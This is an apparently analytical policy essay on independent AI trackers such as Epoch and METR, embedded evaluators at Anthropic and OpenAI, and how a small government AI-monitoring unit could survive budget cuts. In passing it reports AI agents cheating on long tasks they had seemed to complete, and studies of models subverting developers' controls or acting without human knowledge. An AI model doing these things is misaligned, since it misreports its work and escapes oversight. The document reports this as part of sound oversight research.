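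The American centre's extra money this year comes from a US$10 million loan, split over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. If Congress does not approve an increase before the loan runs out, the centre's funding will fall by a third, from about US$15 million to US$10 million. Anyone who had listed the centre's tests, staff and publications beforehand could then record which went first.

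## The record of independent AI trackers

In June 2026 the US administration stopped its testing centre from publishing assessments of AI models. The same month the nonprofit METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR can publish when a government testing body can't, but it depends on donors for money and on companies for access, and a government unit that relies on its figures shares those dependencies.

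### What the trackers measure

Epoch AI tracks AI models, chips and supercomputers. *What is Epoch* describes how the group provides data and short analyses as a public service and also sells them to clients. The group acknowledges there that it changes its focus "fairly often", which is reasonable for a research group but inconvenient for a government that wants the same data series every year.

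METR's best-known measure is a time horizon, like AISI's. METR's *Why donate?* reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months over six years, more than tripling each year. METR's headline horizon uses a 50% success rate and mostly software tasks, while AISI's uses 80% and only cyber tasks, so the two are not directly comparable.

METR has also had to replace tests that became too easy. Most of the tasks behind its original trend took people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 the best models could complete many of them, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). In a newer test, built with Epoch, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that agents can complete versions that would take people weeks. It also reports that agents cheated on some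 long tasks they had seemed to complete, so someone has to inspect the runs before trusting the scores.

Stanford University's AI Index publishes a long annual report on research, test results, investment and policy. It takes some of its data from other trackers, and worked with Epoch on estimates of the cost of developing AI models. If an official finds the same cost in both sources, the two figures may come from a single estimate.

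The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and skilled forecasters for numerical estimates. Its survey of May and June 2026, for example, covered cybercrime losses. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes changes of opinion easier to see. These forecasts can't replace tests of current models, but a government can later check them against what happened.

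| Tracker | How often it publishes | Size | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Throughout the year | US$50.1 million in listed donations since 2022 | Mostly one donor, plus paid work for companies and governments |
| METR | Irregularly, often when a company releases a model | 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff | Foundations, individuals, AISI and a small EU contract |
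| AI Index | Yearly | A team at Stanford | Stanford and outside sponsors, which have included Google and OpenAI |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Several surveys a year | Panels of several hundred people | Mostly philanthropy |

### Donors and free computing

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker known as Open Philanthropy until 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of US$70,000 or more. Those with a stated amount add up to US$50.1 million, and Coefficient Giving gave US$47.8 million (96%) of that. It has also been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, so a change in the donor's priorities could hurt both trackers at once.

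Coefficient Giving's main grant to Epoch fell by 40% between April 2023 and April 2024, then doubled in 2025. A single grant of US$22.7 million in October 2026 made up 45% of the listed total. Epoch doesn't state how long each grant had to last, so these changes may exaggerate the swings in its yearly budget, but they do show how much its funding depends on each renewal.

Epoch also does paid work, and its list of collaborations and consultations includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it measures. It tries to keep full editorial control over anything it publishes. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. But the shares give it a financial interest in the industry it measures, and a fall in their value would reduce its reserves.

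METR has stricter rules. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, described an earlier policy that allowed employee donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. Neither rule covers investors. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both METR and Epoch.

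METR depends more heavily on companies for computing. They give it what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. If they stopped, METR could use donations to buy access to public models, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer refused to share.

METR must also compete with developers for staff, as Barnes pointed out. For 2026 it sought about US$5 million for each of three programmes, or roughly US$15 million in total. The US government's testing centre has about the same amount for all its work, including its temporary loan.

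Grants for a specific purpose can also leave gaps. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced funding to develop tests of autonomous agents and help companies and governments run them. Such a grant can pay to build a test, but someone else may have to pay to run it on every new model after the grant ends.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics that Epoch released in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote original problems for it, and Epoch kept most of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement.

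Some contributors had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role, and critics argued that these contributors had a right to know before deciding whether to help. They also objected that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions behind the score it was advertising. A company could use them to guide its work on a model even without training on them directly.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch then said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to all of them except 50, which Epoch was holding back for independent checks.

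This reply addresses concerns about the secrecy better than concerns about the score. Outsiders can't verify a verbal promise, and 50 problems are enough for only a rough check. If a model solved a quarter of them, its true success rate could be between about 15% and 38%, so Epoch would notice only a large difference between the model's success rate on problems that OpenAI had seen and on those it had not.

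When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, which shows how far a company's own result can be from an outside tester's. The difference does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, because Epoch used a different set of problems and OpenAI may have given the model more computing time.

Epoch now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and lists OpenAI's part in FrontierMath. In March 2025 Coefficient Giving paid US$70,000 for improvements to the benchmark, but OpenAI stayed involved, with a data audit and work on a related set of unsolved problems in 2026. In the same year Epoch used FrontierMath to evaluate a Google DeepMind system, although OpenAI, a competitor, had paid for the original problems. A government analyst who quotes a benchmark should therefore find out who owns the questions, who has seen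 them and who funds the organisation running it.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two developers let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six of them got company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

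| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors inside the company | METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require redactions of sensitive information | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

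OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Short pilots also make it hard to follow trends over time.

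*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised the value of the absence of a veto, but readers may still be unable to check the conclusions. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

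Redaction had mattered much less a few months earlier. In spring 2026 METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without human knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) noted that, apart from stated exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since competitors want to know how a company speeds up its research.

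Access also raises questions about independence. Under the standard in Anthropic's announcement, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's use of free tokens makes operational independence hard to achieve. Apollo and Transluce also offer software for monitoring or analysing AI agents, so the companies they assess could become their customers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

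### Use by governments and parliaments

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research caused most of the acceleration. On 27 November, 22 days after METR published the assessment, the chair of the British House of Commons committee for business and science asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report.

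Anthropic refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote on 4 December that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. White's argument is a good reason not to publish the material, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that could read it in private. The committee would still need someone with the expertise to interpret it.

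This exchange is documented uptake, because MPs used a tracker's finding to question a company. It has not yet changed a policy. The same is true of the other public examples:

- AISI used a METR dataset of AI agents' bad behaviour to test how well different monitors detect it.
- At least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's free software for running large numbers of tests.
- METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.
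- Epoch has advised the EU AI Office and Britain's former science and technology department. Britain's research funding agency ARIA also commissioned work on computing trends, as Epoch AI noted.

Some uses will never become public, because Epoch makes exceptions to its preference for publishing when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

### Trackers that closed or changed hands

Even popular trackers can disappear. Papers with Code recorded the best scores on thousands of machine-learning tests, and many researchers used it to see how fast a field was progressing. Facebook, now Meta, acquired it in 2019 and closed it in July 2025. Copies of the data survived, but old leaderboards are little help to officials who need to assess current models.

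The forecasting platform Foretell lasted longer because it moved between institutions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology launched it in 2020 to help policymakers anticipate changes in technology and security. A University of Maryland laboratory took it over in 2022 and renamed it INFER, and it later moved to RAND. The forecasting continued, but each new host had to find money for it and choose its questions.

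A tracker that changes its legal home is not necessarily in trouble. METR was part of the Alignment Research Center until it became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Epoch began with 13 people, a single grant of US$1.96 million and administrative support from another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities. Both then grew, and each team kept its work when its legal home changed. Papers with Code, by contrast, belonged to a company that could stop running it.

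### What a unit on a minimum budget could use

A government unit with a head, two analysts and no money for test runs could still follow the main trends by using Epoch's data on computing, METR's time horizons and the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates, at little cost beyond staff time. It should save dated copies of any data it relies on and record which version each briefing used. For its most important figures, it should also have a second source with a different main funder.

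A foresight unit that relied on trackers without helping to pay for them would be exposed if they closed. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists expand outside testing, and name METR, Epoch and Apollo among the organisations already doing some of it. They also name RAND, their own employer, so they have an interest in the recommendation. But they make a good case for spreading the work across universities, civil society and government, so that no single closure would end it. AISI already supports METR financially, which gives Britain a way to help sustain an outside source without running it.

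Public data can't replace secret testing. A unit may need to test an unreleased model with classified information about real targets, and it can't give that work to a group without the right clearances. Attackers also target outside testers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key giving access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

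A company's agreement with a private tester does not give a government access. In September 2026, soon after the news that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, METR published its pre-release evaluation of the company's Claude Opus 5.5.

Trackers also lack official standing. METR earlier clarified that it had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its reports can carry great authority among specialists, but ministers are not obliged to read them, nor regulators to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even assessors inside a company may achieve little if their findings do not influence the company's decisions.

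A small government unit that can no longer afford its own tests may still have security clearances, colleagues in the departments that have to act, and access to ministers. It should use its remaining staff to check outside findings and pass them on. At least one of the three people would need enough technical knowledge to explain why METR's and AISI's time horizons differ, and to ask the testers about any evidence a company has removed.

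## Proposals for a monitoring function that survives budget cuts

A unit cut to a few people can still pass on test results, but it needs enough money to keep going and someone with a duty to read those results. Most proposals for monitoring AI focus on what governments should measure and contain little on what should remain after a cut. They do include several mechanisms that could protect a unit, most of which governments have already tried in other fields.

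### From a 2021 proposal to working institutions

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, made the original case for a standing government capacity to measure AI. They argued that governments learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow and left companies knowing far more than officials. They wanted officials to measure AI the same way every time, much as they do inflation.

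They thought a government could pay outsiders to do some of the work but should set the objectives itself and keep the core datasets and tools. They expected an in-house team to produce results better suited to policy, and noted that projects tied to think tanks or companies might not last. They also warned that a government team could fail by becoming a "measurement body" without the right connections to the rest of government. To avoid this, they recommended small pilots for policy teams that needed a particular answer. Their cheapest version gives extra projects to teams in existing agencies. This leaves no separate office to close, though the host agency could drop the projects without anyone noticing.

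The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), written with support from a UK ministry's research programme, proposed a central body to deal directly with developers of general-purpose models, so that regulators would not each make overlapping demands. The institute also wanted developers to tell the government when they began large training runs, voluntarily at first. It left open which legal powers the government would need.

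Three papers from 2026 focus more on what happens after a measurement. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* proposes "if-then" triggers, under which a new capability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to stricter access controls or an independent review. Nobody has tested the framework. *The Closing Window* argues that governments need information before a dangerous model exists, because they could never verify that a developer had deleted every copy. Its options include interviews with developers' staff, protection for whistleblowers and resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

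In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) study "capabilities", meaning things a government can do in a crisis, such as cutting off the computing that a runaway model is using. They collected 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities, and asked whether a competent government could use each capability in time without preparing for it. They rated only 13, each at most twice, so the results are tentative. But 12 of the 13 generally needed preparation, and some scenarios in which humans lose control of AI required 12 capabilities at once. If that is roughly right, a government could receive a perfect warning and still be unable to act on it.

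Governments have since built parts of all these proposals:

| Proposal | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A government team that measures AI | AISI and the US centre | A legal right for either to test models |
| Notice of large training runs | Early access for AISI when developers choose to give it | A British duty to notify |
| Compulsory reporting and resident inspectors | A reporting law in California, and METR staff inside Anthropic by agreement | Inspectors whom a developer can't refuse |
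| Automatic triggers | Developers' voluntary safety frameworks and the EU's Article 90 alert | A trigger that obliges a government to act |
| A lead body for each kind of AI crisis | A UK assessment of 23 general response capabilities | A named owner for the AI part |

AISI goes further than Whittlestone and Clark's original proposal in one respect. They imagined officials testing products that any customer could buy, and ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, but AISI's most influential result, on Claude Mythos Preview, came from a model that was not yet on sale. Governments have done less to measure harm from systems already in use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) found that civil society groups with limited capacity were still driving that work.

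### How quickly a report goes stale

The proposals differ on how often to report. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends a review every quarter or half-year. In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Clark suggested a summary of the field every six months. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that annual surveys go out of date quickly.

The schedule matters because a measure that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2<sup>d/T</sup> in d months. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, revised from 8 months. The table shows the growth between the latest test and just before the next report.

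| Reporting | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4.7 months, with a two-month delay before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 7.9 times |
| Half-yearly | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Quarterly | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| Monthly | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

Reports are much less out of date when they are published quarterly instead of yearly, but publishing monthly adds fairly little further improvement. A monthly report that spends two months in editing and clearance is as out of date as a quarterly one published immediately. A small unit should therefore shorten its clearance process before it pays for more tests.

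The formula assumes smooth growth, but capabilities jump when a company releases a new model. Mythos Preview was above AISI's trend, so its release could have left even a three-month-old report badly out of date. Monthly growth of about 16% may also be too small to distinguish from measurement error. For a unit with little money, the best schedule is probably a quarterly report plus an extra test whenever a major model is released.

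### Law and money

If a unit's work is required by statute, a government has to end it in public. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, for example, set up the independent Climate Change Committee. According to a UK Government memorandum on the Act, the committee must advise on cutting emissions and report to Parliament every year on progress.

The arrangement has survived a change in political mood. In September, the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) concluded that the consensus behind British climate policy "has broken down". Yet a few months earlier, the government had accepted the Climate Change Committee's main advice on emissions for 2038 to 2042, a cut of about 87%, and Parliament had voted it into law (Zemo, *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament*, 2026).

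A later majority can still change a law or withhold the money needed to carry it out. New Zealand's parliament created a legal duty to publish long-term briefings and revised it within six years. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment by withdrawing its funding, without repealing the law that established it. A law for an AI unit should specify the unit's work as well as establish the unit, for example by requiring it to measure listed indicators every quarter. The list should be easier to amend than the law, since tests stop being useful within a couple of years.

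Multi-year funding protects a unit from the yearly budget round and lets it hire people for longer than a single project. But the money can run out all at once, as the US testing centre's loan will. A government could reduce this risk by staggering the grants. If a third of the money came up for renewal each year, a unit that was refused renewal would lose only a third of its budget and would have time to adjust.

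An endowment, like that of the Finnish fund Sitra, needs no renewal but ties up a lot of capital. If a fund can safely spend 3% of its value each year, replacing AISI's estimated £60 million budget would take £2 billion. Protecting only a minimal staff would be much cheaper. At the Canadian federal average used in the earlier cost example, three staff cost C$477,000 a year. An endowment of about C$16 million could cover that, but not the computing for tests.

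### The Climate Change Committee's right to a reply

Unlike most foresight units, the Climate Change Committee is also entitled to a government response to its reports. Under section 37 of the Act, the responsible minister must lay before Parliament a response to the points in each progress report by 15 October of the same year. The minister can extend this deadline by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects.

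| Committee report | Government reply | Days after 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 October 2019 | 0 |
| 2022 | 30 March 2023 | 166 |
| 2023 | Deadline moved to 31 October 2023 | Up to 16 |
| 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 14 |

The deadline is evidently flexible. *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) gave ministers another 16 days to reply. The UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023) appeared more than five months after the usual date. But the government did reply, whereas most of the foresight reports that evaluators have studied received no government reply.

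Ministers can comply with a duty to respond by sending an empty reply. Chris Stark, chief executive of the Committee on Climate Change, called the government's 2019 reply "a plan for a plan" in *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019). Later replies have been strikingly positive. The UK Government's *Accelerating to net zero* says ministers were "already acting or partially acting" on all 35 recommendations, and the Scottish Government accepted or partially accepted all 18 it received in 2025. The Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog that also gets formal replies, welcomed the government's acceptance of most of its recommendations but noted that it had found the government largely off track on its environmental targets (OEP, 2026).

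Formal agreement has not been enough on climate either. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) found credible plans for only 44% of the emissions cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 target. Plans with some risks covered another 15%, and the government's published plans did not cover 17% at all. The vote on the 2038 to 2042 target is stronger evidence of influence, but it followed separate advice, so it does not show that the duty to reply works.

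The duty reliably produces a dated record that others can use. The government responded to 43 recommendations on emissions from the Climate Change Committee's 2025 reports, which UK Government (2025) lists as addressed to it alone. A separate paper, also by the UK Government (2025), gives a detailed answer to each of 59 recommendations on adapting to climate change. The committee can compare such answers with what it finds the next year. It also publishes its criteria for judging policies, so ministers can see what it will count as a credible plan. MPs provide another check, as in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) session on 9 September, where they could question the Climate Change Committee's chief executive before the government's reply for that year was due.

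An AI unit would need a stricter and faster version of the climate reply process. For each finding, the reply should name an action, an official and a date, or give a reason for doing nothing. It should use "partially accepted" only if it specifies which part is accepted. The climate timetable would be too slow, because it allowed 113 days between the 2026 report and the October deadline. In that time, at AISI's estimated rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of 1.7. A 60-day limit would reduce that factor to 1.3.

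### Alerts and the people who receive them

A threshold alert lets the unit warn its readers before the next report is due. The unit and its readers agree in advance on a measurement and on what somebody will do if it passes a certain level, so they can debate what counts as serious while things are calm. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a simple version in European data protection law, which requires companies to report data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, which supports agreeing on the response in advance.

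Choosing the level is harder for AI than for a data breach. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. *The Closing Window* warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and so favours acting early. Thresholds based on computing also become outdated. The paper cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a limit that catches a model today could miss an equally capable one next year.

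Chance also affects the results when tests are expensive and attempts are few. Suppose a unit sends an alert if a model completes a simulated attack in at least 5 of 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 30% would trigger the alert 15% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would fail to trigger it 17% of the time. Requiring a second set of 10 attempts to confirm the result would cut false alarms to about 2%, but the alert would then miss the more capable model 30% of the time. The unit could instead send a provisional notice after the first set and confirm or withdraw it after the second.

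An alert also needs a named recipient. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, which costs little. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007-08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid, when governments built their response networks during the emergency itself. The Cabinet Office led Britain's 2026 assessment of response capabilities with help from GO-Science, but Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody had been named to work out what AI crises would require across departments.

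A named recipient may leave, as the prime minister's adviser on AI did in September 2026. The rule should therefore name a post and a deputy rather than a person. It should also add a second recipient outside the government, much as Finland's parliament receives the government's report on the future.

A second reader also helps with the worry that closeness to ministers softens findings. Whittlestone and Clark wanted the measurers inside government to create a "tighter loop" with policymakers, but that loop also gives ministers chances to ask for gentler wording. The Climate Change Committee, which has its own legal standing, could tell ministers in 2026 that they were "not moving fast enough". AISI's letter that November was also stark, even though the July reorganisation had moved AISI from the science department to the Cabinet Office, nearer the prime minister. But that is only one case,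 and the prime minister seems to have welcomed the warning. A safer rule would be for the unit's head to approve the text and send it to Parliament, without further clearance, a fixed number of days after the minister gets it.

### Publication and shared measurement

A unit that publishes by default releases its results unless somebody gives a reason not to. The Climate Change Committee's progress reports work this way because the law requires the committee to send them to Parliament. Outsiders can then check the findings, and they notice if a report is missing.

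The main weakness is that some AI results could help attackers, which gives a government an excuse to hide results that merely embarrass it. A unit could limit this abuse, without helping attackers much, by publishing its testing schedule, the number of results it has withheld and the job title of whoever decided to withhold them.

Clark warned the UK taskforce against "producing paper", because reports on the state of the field can feel like policy work while having little effect. For a small unit, a page of comparable figures each quarter is more useful than a long annual survey.

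Shared international measurement protects the data if one country stops collecting them. Workplace injuries are already measured this way. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, national authorities collect the figures and the International Labour Organization combines them for comparison. The institute also lists two problems with incident reporting that would affect AI. Organisations under-report when they fear penalties, and changes in reporting standards make trends hard to follow.

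AI testers would first have to agree on what they are measuring, since even AISI and METR use different success rates for their time horizons. Sharing also tempts each government to rely on the others, as many rely on Britain for the International AI Safety Report. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a shared library of crisis scenarios as an easier place to start. It contains no intelligence, so allies could exchange it without the usual secrecy problems.

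### Cutting fifteen people to three

Clark's 2023 staffing list gives a realistic starting point for a worked example. Its smallest version has 15 people:

- three engineers to run models
- two engineers to maintain the computing
- one engineer to look after the test suite
- five researchers to build tests
- two project managers
- one communications specialist
- one leader

In an illustrative case, a government cuts this unit to three people but leaves it some money for test runs. The three work a total of 660 days a year, or 220 each. Before the cut, the unit tested eight topics every quarter. Testing one topic once, including checking and writing up, takes 30 days of staff time, and keeping the tests usable takes another 120 days a year. The head of the unit has three options.

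| Use of staff time | Keep all topics thinly | Keep analysis, drop briefing | Keep a few indicators, one recipient and an alert rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 480 days: eight topics twice a year | 480 days: four topics every quarter | 360 days: three indicators every quarter |
| Keeping tests usable | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days |
| Briefing | 40 days | None | 40 days |
| Alerts | None | None | 60 days |
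| Left for anything unexpected | 20 days | 60 days | 80 days |

Each option damages different steps between signal and decision:

| Step | Keep all topics thinly | Keep analysis, drop briefing | Keep a few indicators, one recipient and an alert rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Weak: results are up to six months old | Works for four topics | Works for three indicators, poor elsewhere |
| Checking | Broken: three people can't be expert in eight subjects | Works | Works, with outside help on surprising results |
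| Writing up | Weak: caveats get lost | Works | Works, using a fixed one-page format |
| Delivery | Weak: too many audiences for 40 days | Broken | Works while the recipient's post is filled |
| Reading | Weak: readers get eight thin updates | Broken: nobody is there to explain the results | Works if the recipient has a technical adviser |
| Response | Left to chance | Left to chance | Depends on a duty to respond |

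If a unit keeps all its topics after a budget cut, nobody on staff will know enough about most of them to spot a faulty result. Cyber capability will also grow 2.4 times between tests if it doubles every 4.7 months. Most managers will still be tempted to keep every topic, because no client loses a service and the website looks the same.

Dropping the briefing appeals to researchers because it protects the quality of the research, but it frees little time. Giving up briefings and alerts saves 100 days, less than it takes to test one more topic every quarter. The unit also loses its only dependable way of reaching a decision-maker.

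A team of three is therefore best used to track a few indicators for one recipient, with a rule for when to alert that recipient, though the unit will know less than it did before. It needs one person who can run the tests, one who can check and explain them, and a head with security clearance and access to the recipient. Clark's list is heavily technical, so a manager who just kept the three best engineers would end up with the second option by accident.

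The rule can be short. If a model passes the agreed level on a listed test, the head sends a one-page note to the security minister within two working days and copies it to the second reader. The head should write the rule, choose the indicators and record how to run each test while all 15 people are still there, because after the cuts nobody will have the time and the people who built the tests will have left.

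### Would a protected minimum backfire?

A finance ministry that learns a unit can function with three people may ask why the unit has 15. In a similar case, the defence secretary cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office back to its core legal function.

A government can reduce this risk by defining the minimum as work to be done rather than a number of staff. A minimum of three posts is easy to treat as a target. A duty to publish three indicators every quarter, with a second person checking each result, is harder to meet with too few people, and a missed quarter is visible. The law could also require the minister to tell Parliament which topics the unit has stopped testing. These rules would make a cut more embarrassing, but they could not prevent it.

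How openly a unit should plan for cuts also depends on its prospects. AISI's budget is growing, so it would gain little from publicising how small it could get, and it could keep a contingency plan private. A unit that already expects a deep cut has more to gain from publishing the minimum it could shrink to. The US intelligence agencies' Strategic Futures Group had no public minimum, and it still lost everything in a single cut.

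Another risk of fixed indicators is that the next serious problem will be one nobody listed. Mengesha and colleagues give two examples. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios that officials drew up in the mid-2000s involved terrorism, and the set kept shaping plans long after the threats had changed.

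The illustrative unit has 80 days a year for the unexpected, about an eighth of its time. That is too little for proper horizon scanning, so the unit would need to rely on others to spot new developments. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by monitoring public reports of AI harm, which costs little. Whistleblowers could reveal problems inside companies that no outside test would find, though the Ada Lovelace Institute cautions that this depends on individuals coming forward. The trackers and foresight teams the unit already follows could also propose a new indicator at each review.

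Replacing an indicator breaks the series that makes monitoring useful. The unit should run the old and new tests side by side for at least two quarters, so that readers can tell a change in AI capabilities from a change in the test.
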